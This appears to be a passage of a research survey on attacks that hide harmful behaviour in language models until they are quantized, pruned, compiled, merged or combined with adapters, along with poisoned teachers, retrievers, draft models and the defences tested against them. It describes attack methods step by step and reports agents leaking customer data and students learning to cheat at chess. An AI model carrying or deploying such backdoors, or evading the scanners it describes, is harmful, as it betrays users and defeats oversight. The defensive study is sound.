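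Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the insecure-code model. When quantized to Q4_K_M, it scored 64.8 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 38.3 on the programming test HumanEval, while the original model scored 65.9 and 37.9 at full precision.

The researchers also built models that lose their safety training when quantized. Their version of Qwen2.5-3B complied with 8.0% of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 93.7% in Q4_K_M. In the audits by Kadadekar and Kaya, ordinary Q4_K_M compression changed refusal rates by only a few percentage points by the more reliable measures. A developer who finds a jump this large between a model and its quantized build therefore has good reason to suspect an attack.

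The attack worked only partly against other kinds of quantization. With 4-bit GPTQ, the share of secure code from Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 96.0% to 42.6%, but the brand name appeared in only 1.1% of replies. HQQ, which also optimises its rounding, gave similar results, with 13.0% secure code and the brand name in 1.3% of replies. So in 2025 there was still some reason to think that the more elaborate quantization methods offered partial protection.

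### Hiding harm in the weights that pruning removes

Pruning gives an attacker a different opening, because it deletes weights instead of rounding them. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, built models that become harmful when a user prunes them with any of the three methods available in vLLM. Each method gives every weight a score and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero:

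- Magnitude pruning uses the score |W|, the weight's size, and compares all the weights in a layer.
- Wanda uses |W| · ‖X‖₂ and compares the weights in each row.
- SparseGPT uses |W|² / diag((XᵀX + λI)⁻¹) and compares weights in blocks, usually of 128 columns. It then adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

X is a table of the signals entering the layer while the model reads sample text, with one column for each input. ‖X‖₂ is the overall strength of the signal in the column for the weight's input. The constant λ keeps the matrix inverse stable, and "diag" selects the entry for that same input.

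Magnitude pruning and Wanda can rank weights differently. If a weight of 0.5 receives a signal of strength 1 and a weight of 0.2 receives one of strength 4, magnitude pruning removes the 0.2 first. Wanda scores them 0.5 and 0.8, so it removes the 0.5 first. Wanda and SparseGPT are more closely related. If the inputs were unrelated to each other and λ were zero, SparseGPT's score would be |W|² · ‖X‖₂², the square of Wanda's, so both would rank the weights the same way. The researchers found that in real models the scores of all three methods agree well enough that an attacker needs to calculate only Wanda's.

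The attack then has three steps:

1. Run the model on sample text and calculate a Wanda score for every weight.
2. Train the harmful behaviour into the top-scoring half of the weights, with the others frozen.
3. Freeze everything except the lowest-scoring 1% or 5%, and train those few weights until the model behaves well again.

The published model seems harmless because the low-scoring weights cancel the planted behaviour. When a user prunes the model, those weights are removed and the harmful behaviour remains. Users commonly remove 20% to 50% of the weights, which easily includes the lowest-scoring 5%. In most tests, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights that hid the harm, even though the researchers used different sample text for scoring and pruning.

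The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the original model's figures in brackets. In the 2:4 pattern, which some chips can process faster, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero.

| Version | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Replies naming McDonald's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 2.0 (7.3) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.0) |
| Magnitude, 20% removed | 92.3 (9.0) | 95.5 (0.3) | 94.3 (0.0) |
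| Wanda, 20% | 93.3 (6.7) | 93.0 (0.8) | 63.5 (0.0) |
| Wanda, 50% | 92.3 (16.3) | 97.3 (2.9) | 98.8 (0.0) |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 63.7 (29.3) | 63.2 (1.8) | 83.5 (0.1) |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 22.0 (6.0) | 70.4 (0.3) | 9.1 (0.0) |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 36.0 (14.3) | 78.3 (2.7) | 34.0 (0.0) |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 19.3 (18.7) | 21.4 (2.9) | 4.7 (0.0) |

The study covered five models with about 7 to 9 billion weights each. The highest success rates were 95.7% for answering harmful requests, 98.7% for refusing harmless ones and 99.5% for naming the restaurant chain.

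SparseGPT was the hardest method to exploit, possibly because its adjustments to the remaining weights disturb what the attacker planted. After pruning with the 2:4 pattern, the attacked Llama answered 19.3% of harmful requests and the original Llama answered 18.7%, so almost all the harm came from ordinary pruning.

None of the defences that the researchers tried was both reliable and practical. They first replaced the general sample text used for pruning with harmful requests and refusals. With SparseGPT, this cut the share of harmful requests that Llama answered from 36.0% to 0.1%, but lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by about four points. With Wanda, it made no useful difference. Putting the repaired weights back into the pruned model worked well when the researchers knew which weights had been repaired. A user would have to guess them from the attacked model's own scores, and with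 Wanda, a model restored that way still answered between 36% and 75% of harmful requests.

Further training on refusals brought the rate close to zero after five updates. However, a user would need to know which behaviour to train against, and training on general instructions alone did not help. Quantizing the pruned model to 8 or 4 bits left the attack largely intact.

### The 2026 attacks

Attacks published in 2026 were more effective and affected more kinds of application. Song and colleagues kept the exact ranges but trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one harmful and one harmless. Their method trains the model to make the harmful reply more probable than the harmless one by a set margin, then reverses this goal to hide the behaviour at full precision. After this contrastive training, models refused up to 86.0% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers at rates of up to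 97.7%.

In *AgentQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) attacked agents, which are models that can operate other software through connected tools. An agent's planted reply can take effect before anyone reads it. If the printer company's assistant could send diagnostic reports, for example, a certain phrase in a document might make the quantized model send customers' details with them. They found that the earlier training methods damaged the model's ability to write valid tool requests, so the other software rejected its output. They solved this by planting the behaviour with a LoRA adapter in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, leaving unchanged the layers most responsible for formatting tool requests. They then merged the adapter into the model. At full precision, the trigger phrase never produced the planted action in held-out tests. After quantization, it produced the action 76–100% of the time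 in the format where the attack worked best for each combination of model and task.

*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack with the widest reach. It works on AWQ, GPTQ and the GGUF I-quants, which use sample text to optimise their rounding. The attacker adds a few very large weights, called outliers, to chosen blocks, and does not need to keep weights inside ranges. In the earlier example with seven allowed values, replacing 0.05 with an outlier of 8.0 would raise the scale from 0.80 to 8.0. Every weight between about −1.33 and 1.33 would then round to zero, including 0.80, −0.31 and 0.12. The attacker can therefore choose which parts of the model quantization will set to zero, much as in the pruning attack. This removed most of the remaining hope that complexity made some methods safe.

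Rounding can also disrupt planted behaviour that was not designed to survive it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of simple 8-bit and 4-bit rounding on models with planted target text. Every 4-bit test that gave a result scored zero for that text. But only three of the six models had reproduced the text exactly before rounding, so the zeros from the others are weak evidence of disruption. The tests did not use GPTQ, AWQ or GGUF files, or cover attackers who plan for quantization.

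### Compilers, converters and quantization tools

Before a model runs, a compiler may also translate it into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler often rearranges the arithmetic to make it faster. Subtracting 0.1 from 0.1x + 0.3 is mathematically the same as calculating 0.1x + 0.2, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the two versions can give slightly different results.

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured these differences for three image classifiers and three widely used compilers. Compilation changed the outputs by less than a millionth, and no classification changed in samples of 100 images. The researchers then built image classifiers that turn this difference into a backdoor. Many networks contain layers that block any signal below a threshold. The researchers chose a trigger and a threshold so that the triggered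 signal stayed just below the threshold in the original model and rose just above it in the compiled one. They trained the rest of the network to choose the attacker's class whenever the signal got through.

The trigger worked on 100% of images after compilation. Before compilation it had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. The researchers also report that the method extends to text models, but most of their evidence comes from images.

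Compiling a model can change its answers even when nobody has tampered with it. Chen and colleagues looked for inputs on which a model's two highest-scoring answers were almost tied, since a tiny change can reverse their order. They found such natural triggers in 31 of 100 popular models on Hugging Face. Similar near-ties occur when language models pick tokens. The best-documented risk of converting a model from one file format to another is that the converter can drop settings, as with the missing tokenizer fields in Ollama's library.

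In all these attacks, the compression software or compiler works as intended. An attacker who controls the quantization tool, however, doesn't need to alter the original model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a method that plants a backdoor by choosing whether to round selected weights up or down. A quantized file from an untrusted publisher can therefore be harmful even if the original model is clean. Rebuilding the file with a trusted tool protects against this, but not against an original model that someone has altered to become harmful when quantized.

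### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The compression-activated attacks described here are researchers' demonstrations. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) reviews the main attacks on quantized language models and lists only academic ones. Neither this paper nor Egashira and colleagues' studies of GGUF files and pruning report such an attack in a model that a stranger had uploaded.

This gives little indication of how common such models are, because the researchers tested models they had altered themselves and did not survey the hubs. A survey would be laborious because researchers would have to compress each model in several ways and then test it for behaviours that nobody had specified in advance.

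### Repairs that change the weights or the rounding

The simplest repair is still to add random noise to the weights before quantizing. Egashira and colleagues found that this works on k-quants too, but that the right amount of noise depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-3B, noise with a typical size of 0.001 restored code security to its original level with little loss of ability. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 already did some damage.

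Yang and colleagues replaced random noise with a deliberate push. Their method, QVec, quantizes the model once and records how far each weight moved. It then moves the full-precision weights a little in the opposite direction before quantizing them again:

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

Q(W) is the quantized model and α sets the strength of the push. The attacker's block from the earlier example contains 0.80, −0.15, −0.10 and 0.13, and rounds to the harmful 0.80, −0.27, 0 and 0. With α = 0.3, the weights become 0.80, −0.115, −0.13 and 0.169, which round to 0.80, 0, 0 and 0.27. Two of the four weights have crossed into a neighbouring range, so the quantized block is no longer the one the attacker prepared.

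Yang and colleagues test several values of α and discard any that reduce accuracy too much. From the rest, they choose the one that best suppresses the attack. This choice requires examples of the attack, which a user who merely suspects a model will not have.

*Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents QuantGuard, which uses training to decide which rounding choices to reverse. The training keeps the model's outputs and weights close to the originals and needs only a small set of harmless examples. In tests on six language models, QuantGuard reduced the attacks' effects to about the level seen in a clean model. The same team's simpler method, FlipGuard, changes the weights with the largest rounding errors. Seo and colleagues tested it set to change 15% of the weights.

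### How ReQOR repairs a model

ReQOR corrects the quantized model's outputs without changing its weights. It assumes the full-precision model behaves well and can serve as a reference, which is true by design in these attacks.

Comparing the two models' internal signals directly would be misleading. An error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so a late layer can look faulty when it is only passing on earlier errors. ReQOR therefore gives the full-precision and quantized versions of each layer component the same input x, taken from a run of the quantized model. The difference between their outputs is

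c(x) = f_F(x) − f_Q(x)

where f_F is the full-precision component and f_Q the quantized one. Seo and colleagues collected these differences while the quantized model wrote up to 16 tokens in reply to each of 50 harmless prompts. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, to find the directions in which the differences were largest. With those directions as the columns of a matrix B, the repaired component is

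f*(x) = f_Q(x) + (f_F(x) − f_Q(x)) BBᵀ

Multiplying by BBᵀ keeps the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. Suppose the full-precision version of a component outputs (1.0, 0.5) and the quantized version outputs (0.4, 0.4), a difference of (0.6, 0.1). If the only chosen direction is the first output, the repair adds (0.6, 0) to the quantized output, giving (1.0, 0.4).

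The correction has the same form as a LoRA adapter, but ReQOR calculates it directly instead of training it, so the user doesn't need to keep the full-precision model in memory. Restoring 32 directions raised the average size of the test models from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. Restoring every direction found in the sample raised it to 4.90 GiB, which gives up much of the saving from quantization.

The repair's success depends on which directions it restores. In three test cases, restoring the 32 strongest directions eliminated the planted behaviour, while restoring 32 random ones left it in 64%, 12% and 85% of replies, close to the rates without repair.

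Part of the benefit comes from using inputs from the quantized model. Under certain conditions, ReQOR gives exactly the same correction as two existing methods designed only to recover lost accuracy. In one comparison, one of these methods left the attack working on 6.7% of harmful prompts with inputs from the full-precision model, and on none with the quantized model's own replies. Existing tools might therefore become useful defences with a modest change.

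### How the repairs compare

Seo and colleagues tested the repairs on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights and three attacks that keep weights within ranges. The table shows the results for Song and colleagues' attack on Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. The MMLU scores are averages over all attacked versions of this model.

| Repair | Replies naming McDonald's (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) | MMLU |
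|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 33.6 | 88.2 | 60.7 |
| Noise of 0.0001 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 33.1 | 61.8 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 60.2 |
| QVec | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 55.2 |
| QuantGuard | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 61.1 |
| FlipGuard | 0.0 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 57.9 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 0.0 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 62.4 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 63.7 |

Noise of 0.001 stopped the attack almost as well as the newest methods and takes far less work, but the right level is hard to choose. Noise of 0.0001 left up to 47.6% of attacks working in other tests, and noise of 0.01 ruined the models. A user could choose the strongest noise that leaves benchmark scores intact, but could not confirm that it was strong enough without knowing what the attacker had planted.

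No method was best in every test. Under Song and colleagues' attack, Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused 11.3% of harmless requests with full ReQOR, compared with 1.3% with QuantGuard. Gemma-2-2B still answered 63.0% of harmful requests with QuantGuard, but none with full ReQOR. The results may overstate QVec's loss of accuracy, because Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3 for every model instead of searching for a value that preserved accuracy.

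The differences were much clearer when Seo and colleagues tested the methods against Zhan and colleagues' planted outliers. The success rates in this table are averages over eight cases in which the attack worked without a repair. The middle columns follow Seo and colleagues' comparison of what each method requires.

| Repair | What it changes | Needs attack results to choose its settings | Needs training | Outlier attack success (%) |
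|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No | No | 68.2 |
| Noise of 0.001 | All weights | Yes | No | 58.7 |
| QVec | All weights, against the rounding shift | Yes | No | 65.6 |
| QuantGuard | Rounding choices | No | Yes | 69.4 |
| FlipGuard | Weights with large errors | Yes | No | Not reported |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | Outputs of each component | No | No | 6.9 |
| ReQOR, all directions | Outputs of each component | No | No | 0.3 |

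Noise fails because an outlier makes the gaps between allowed values much larger than the noise. With an outlier of 8.0 in the block, a weight of 0.12 would have to exceed 1.33 to avoid rounding to zero, so noise of 0.001 makes no difference. Seo and colleagues suggest that QuantGuard fails for a similar reason, because it can change which allowed value a weight rounds to, but the outlier has already spread those values too far apart. ReQOR avoids the problem by adding back the missing output without using the coarse set of values.

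ReQOR's developers tested it themselves, and none of the attacks they used was designed to defeat it. An attacker trying to do so would aim to leave little trace on harmless prompts, because ReQOR examines only those. A behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger phrase appears, as in AgentQ, might evade ReQOR this way, but Seo and colleagues did not test one.

The repairs also start from the full-precision weights. Someone who has downloaded only a quantized GGUF file would have to get the original model, apply a repair and quantize it again. They would have little evidence for choosing a repair, because the main tests of QuantGuard and ReQOR used LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, not k-quants.

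## 2025 and 2026: adapters, merged models, teacher models and helper models

An application can pick up unwanted behaviour from models other than the one that writes its replies. Adapters and merging bring another model's changes directly into the main model's weights. In distillation, the main model learns from a teacher model's output. A helper model can control what the main model receives or what reaches the user, without changing the main model's weights.

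### Why adapters add up

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, to a base model's weights W. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the sum, including a scaling factor, as

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the change. For an input x, the adapter adds (α/r)BAx to the layer's output, so A determines which signals the adapter responds to and B determines what it adds.

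If a developer loads two adapters, the engine adds both products to W. Suppose a layer receives two signals. The first carries the user's question, and the second is 1 if a certain phrase appears in the text and 0 otherwise. A useful adapter responds only to the first signal and a harmful one only to the second.

| Input | Useful adapter adds | Harmful adapter adds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
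| (1, 0), phrase absent | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1), phrase present | (0.5, 0) | (0, 5) | (0.5, 5) |

Without the phrase, the pair behaves exactly like the useful adapter alone. Real layers carry thousands of overlapping signals, so two adapters usually interfere with each other somewhat. An attacker can reduce the interference by putting the harmful changes in layers that the useful adapter doesn't modify.

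### A backdoor that survives merging

The idea came from an experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*. They trained a maths adapter for Llama-2-7B on data in which about 1 to 2% of the examples were poisoned. With this adapter, the model mentioned Amazon in 92.5% of its answers to questions about OpenAI, but scored almost the same on a maths test as it did with a clean adapter (29.9% compared with 30.2%).

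The researchers then removed parts of the adapter to find where the backdoor was. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Without the adapter's feed-forward part, the share of answers naming Amazon fell to 35%, but the maths score did not fall. Most of the backdoor was therefore in the feed-forward part, which the maths skill did not need.

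LoRATK, a later version of this attack, builds on that result. The attacker trains one backdoor adapter that changes only the feed-forward layers, then merges it with useful adapters that change only the attention layers. The merge needs no further training, so the attacker can use the same backdoor with many popular adapters and publish the merged adapters as improved versions.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retested LoRATK on two newer models. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the merged adapter lowered accuracy on 3,270 yes-or-no questions from 73.4% to 72.4% or 72.5%, depending on the type of trigger. That drop would have given a developer little reason for concern, but the model's refusal rate on 99 harmful requests fell from 98–99% to 9–10%.

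The other model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, is a poor test of the attack because it refused at most 2% of the requests before the merge. Li and colleagues identified refusals by their wording, which can miscount them, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of nearly 90 points.

### Poisoning an adapter with 25 examples

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The adapter turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts that try to give a model unauthorised instructions. Lelle started with 546 clean training examples and added injections labelled "benign" that began with a trigger phrase, a reference to an RFC (one of the numbered documents that define internet standards).

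| Poisoned examples | Injections with the trigger that passed the filter (%) | Accuracy on ordinary test prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 95.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 31.1 | 94.5 |
| 20 | 72.8 | 96.3 |
| 24 | 93.9 | 95.7 |
| 25 | 100.0 | 95.7 |

The figures for 15, 20 and 24 examples are averages over three training runs, and the others come from single runs. Poisoning about 4% of the training data was enough to create a backdoor that always worked, with no loss of accuracy that a buyer could notice. The larger Qwen 2.5 7B needed even less poisoned data. In that model, five poisoned examples let 58% of triggered injections through, and the attack was fully effective by 15.

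A smaller adapter was somewhat more resistant to poisoning. With 25 poisoned examples, triggered injections succeeded 52.8% of the time on average at rank 8, compared with 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was about the same at all three ranks.

The backdoor also responded to phrases that were not in the training data. References to any RFC let an injection through 96% of the time, compared with 17% for references to other standards with the same sentence structure. The model had learned to react to the token "RFC" rather than to citations in general. In Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor responded instead to "per", the ordinary word at the start of the same trigger. A tester therefore can't predict which part of a phrase will activate the backdoor, even with access to the training data.

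### Testing and scanning adapters

Lelle's behavioural test puts many phrases in front of known injections and counts how often the injections get through with each phrase. It looks for a single phrase that stands out and for a high average over all the phrases. On a set of 34 adapters, the test separated poisoned from clean ones perfectly when some phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83 to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. The test also worked on the two other models without new settings. But when a second, longer trigger was built from common English words, the backdoor did not respond to any other category of phrase in the test, and the search for a standout phrase failed entirely.

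The other method scans the weights without running the model. Lelle calculated the overall size of each table of changes in an adapter and scored the adapter by how much these sizes varied. On the 1.5B model, the scores also separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. On the 7B model, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The random starting point of training affected the sizes more than the poison did. A threshold set for rank 16 also missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. Before using such a scan, a defender would have to train reference adapters for the same base model and rank.

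Attackers can also design an adapter to look normal to a scanner. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) started from six of other people's published adapters, without using their training data. They generated substitute data, trained a heavily poisoned copy of each adapter and blended it with the original, keeping the clean weights where the original task depended on them most. On four of the six, this reduced accidental activations of the backdoor by 50 to 70% compared with other methods.

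The weight scanner PEFTGuard had achieved near-perfect accuracy on 13,300 adapters, but Li and colleagues report that it detected none of these blended adapters.

A reasoning model's visible reasoning is not a reliable check either. In *Unreal Thinking*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built adapters that change both the stated reasoning and the answer when a trigger appears.

There is little evidence on adapters that are harmless alone but harmful together. Such combinations are possible in principle because LoRA adds each adapter's changes to the model's weights, and two changes can each be too small or too indirect to matter until they are combined. The closest demonstrations come from merging whole models.

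### How merging works

Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of the same base model into one, usually to collect their skills without further training. The simplest method averages the weights. If a weight is 0.70 in a coding model and 0.40 in a multilingual model, the merged model gets 0.55. A more general formula, called task arithmetic, starts from the base model:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

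Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the changes that fine-tuning made to the base weights in each model, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change to keep. If a base weight is 0.50, the changes are 0.20 and −0.10, and both λ values are one half, the result is 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.55, the same as the average of the two fine-tuned weights. An adapter is also a set of changes to a base model, so the same arithmetic applies.

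Other methods, such as TIES and DARE, first discard some of the changes to reduce interference. Merging is common on model hubs, where more than 160 merged models are derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

### Models that become harmful when merged

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TrojanMerge, an attack in which the attacker publishes two models with hidden changes that combine to break refusals when the models are merged. Suppose that lowering a certain weight by 0.3 would help to break a model's refusals. The attacker can lower it by 0.8 in one model and raise it by 0.2 in the other. Neither model then has the harmful value, but averaging the two lowers the weight by 0.3. The attacker makes such paired changes across whole tables of weights, choosing them so that each model keeps its skills and most of its refusals.

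The researchers tested pairs of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on 520 harmful requests. Merges of the untampered models gave harmful answers to between 1.9% and 24.0% of the requests, while merges of the tampered models did so for between 71.9% and 85.4%.

The description of the tampered models as "harmless alone" was only partly true. In the Llama 2 pair, one tampered model answered 26.3% of the requests by itself, compared with 3.1% for the original. In the Llama 3 pair, one answered 23.3%, compared with 1.0% for the original. A developer who compared these models with their originals would have had a warning before merging. The attack also works only if the victim chooses both of the attacker's models.

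*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, SMOKE, that removes both weaknesses. The attacker tampers with one model, and the attack works when a developer merges it with untampered models that the attacker has never seen. Before merging, the tampered model still refuses harmful requests that contain the trigger, but only narrowly, so the change in weights from almost any merge makes it comply. During training, the attacker simulates merges by adding artificial weight changes, and adjusts those changes to make the backdoor as hard as possible to activate. Without that adjustment, the trigger worked on at most 12.5% of requests after merging.

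The table shows results after merging with one other model by task arithmetic. Except in the last two columns, the figures are the percentages of 120 harmful requests that the model did not refuse. The last two columns show how well a detector called BEAT distinguished requests with the trigger from requests without it, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Alone, with trigger | Merged, no trigger | Merged, with trigger | BEAT before merging | BEAT after merging |
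|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 10.8 | 92.5 | 50.2 | 94.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 2.5 | 86.7 | 57.4 | 96.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 51.1 | 100.0 |

Merging with TIES or DARE gave similar results, as did adding a third model. Before the merge, BEAT had almost nothing to detect, so a hub that checks each uploaded model separately would probably approve this one.

BEAT examines individual requests, and its good results after merging came from test requests that included the real trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to run BEAT while the application is in use, because a single test before release would probably not contain it.

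A merged model can also inherit a backdoor that was already active in one of its source models. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes how this can happen with a single malicious source. Testing each source can in principle reveal that kind of backdoor, but it can't replace testing the merged model.

### Safety training lost in a merge

Merging can weaken refusals without any attacker, depending on what the developer merges. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports merging two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the base models they came from. Base models have had little or no safety training. As the share of base weights grew from 10% to 90%, scores on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model avoids toxic text, fell and settled near the base models' level of about 43 to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, staying between 60 and 62% for Qwen,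 so the merged models avoided toxic text less without having gained dangerous knowledge.

The paper argues that such merges add no new risk to the world, because anyone can already download the base model. That may be true, but it doesn't help a company that chose the chat model for its safer behaviour.

Merges between models that all have safety training can be much safer. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) includes a test of ten pairwise merges of Llama 2 models, at both 7 and 13 billion weights. On average, the merged models complied with 0.0% of plain harmful requests. This test used no jailbreaks, so passing it meets only a minimum standard of safety.

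Merging in a model's safety behaviour can weaken the skill that a developer wanted. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), merges of a model trained to refuse with one trained to classify requests kept the refusals but lost most of the ability to classify. The changes from refusal training were four to five times larger in each layer than those from classification training, so they outweighed them when the two were combined. A developer could check for this imbalance before merging by comparing the sizes of the two sets of changes.

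### What students inherit from teachers

A student model learns what its teacher's text contains, including mistakes and slanted opinions. Developers can filter these out, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a form of transfer that filtering does not stop, which they called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a teacher told to love owls wrote only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

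The effect depended on the two models sharing a base, and did not appear when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model, for example. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect. A plausible explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes its choice of digits. A student with the same starting weights could most easily reproduce those choices through weight changes similar to the teacher's, which would also give it the preference.

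Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more serious traits could pass this way. In one experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. In another, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. In both, the student trained only on number sequences from the teacher. In a third experiment, the teacher had learned to count letters, and the student trained on its answers to unrelated instructions.

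| Behaviour | Comparison | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in French after a female name | 0.0% after male names | 23.5% |
| Tries to cheat in a chess game | 10.9% in the untrained model | 58.3% |
| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% in the untrained model | 59.8% |

Student models trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher, or from teachers with random changes, cheated in at most 7.3% of chess games. The extra training alone therefore did not cause the cheating, which depended on the content of the numbers.

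In the French and chess experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the finished text. The letter-counting student needed only text. In a harder test, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, a student learned part of the skill from probabilities, but from text it learned only the format of the answers. A student trained only on its teacher's published replies may therefore inherit less.

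It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary distillation. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank, and disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies about favourite animals when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% when it had none. The model's normal rate was 8.9%.

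The two studies are compatible, because Dubiński and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA. Together they show that hidden transfer is possible but sensitive to the set-up. The experiments also used teachers in which researchers had planted strong traits, so there is little evidence on whether weaker biases, such as a slight preference for one brand, pass unnoticed between commercial models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B should be less exposed to hidden transfer because its teacher had a different base model, though it could still learn faults that appear in the training text.

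A developer who wants to check a student doesn't know what trait to look for. It may not match the teacher's exactly, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up related traits. One defence adds the instruction that produced the trait to the training examples, so that the student doesn't learn the trait as a general habit. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that such preventive methods require knowing the trait in advance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes another approach that looks for the trait in the student's LoRA changes and needs neither the teacher nor its data.

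### A compromised search model

The printer company's assistant uses a helper model to find the right manual passages. Suppose the helper model should turn a question about paper jams into the numbers (0.9, 0.1), close to the correct passage at (0.8, 0.2). A tampered helper model could place the question at (0.1, 0.9) instead, close to a passage the attacker wrote. The main model would then base its answer on the attacker's passage, even though nobody had altered the main model's weights.

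*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) applies this idea to coding assistants. The tampered search model retrieves insecure code for chosen questions and works normally for all others. The attack also requires the insecure code to be in the collection that the assistant searches, which is easier to arrange when the collection includes public websites or code than when it contains only a company's own manuals.

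Carelessly retraining a search model tends to shift its results for every question, which users might notice. *DisarmRAG* (2025) therefore presents a narrower change, intended to stop the main model from correcting false information in the passages it receives. Both studies describe attacks designed by researchers, and neither is evidence that anyone has used a tampered search model against a real application.

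A search model can also fail because it is weak. If it misses the right passage, the main model may answer from memory or from an irrelevant page, and testing only the main model would not reveal the problem.

### A compromised safety filter

Lelle's poisoned adapter compromised a filter for prompt injections. The test set contained 60 injections. When the trigger came before the injection, the filter classified all 60 as harmless. Without the trigger, it caught 91.7%, the same share as the clean version. A company that bought the filter and tested it on ordinary injections would conclude that it worked, but anyone who knew the trigger could get injections past it.

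Even the clean filter missed about one injection in twelve, so an assistant with access to customers' details or connected tools needs other protections besides a filter.

### A draft model that is wrong or hostile

Some inference engines use a small draft model to generate text faster. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass and accepts or rejects each one. In the standard method, speculative decoding, the engine accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the main model and the draft model assign to it.

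If a hostile draft model gives a harmful word a probability of 0.8 and the main model gives it 0.2, the engine accepts the proposed word with probability 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. The word is therefore proposed and accepted 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the time, as often as the main model would have chosen it. After a rejection, the engine draws a replacement only from tokens that the draft model rated less likely than the main model did, so the overall probabilities still match the main model's.

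A poor draft model therefore slows the assistant down but doesn't change what it tends to write, as *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) also explains. This holds only if the engine applies the rule exactly. An engine that accepts "close enough" tokens to save time gives the draft model some influence over the reply.

Research on this subject has concentrated on hostile inputs, so there is little evidence on tampered draft models. *Mistletoe* (2026) describes short additions to a prompt that make the main model reject most of the draft model's proposals, without altering the draft model. This removes the gain in speed but leaves the answers largely unchanged. Speculative decoding can also leak information, because the time between tokens depends on how many proposals the main model accepts. *Speedbumps* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which these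 timing differences revealed information about users' questions.

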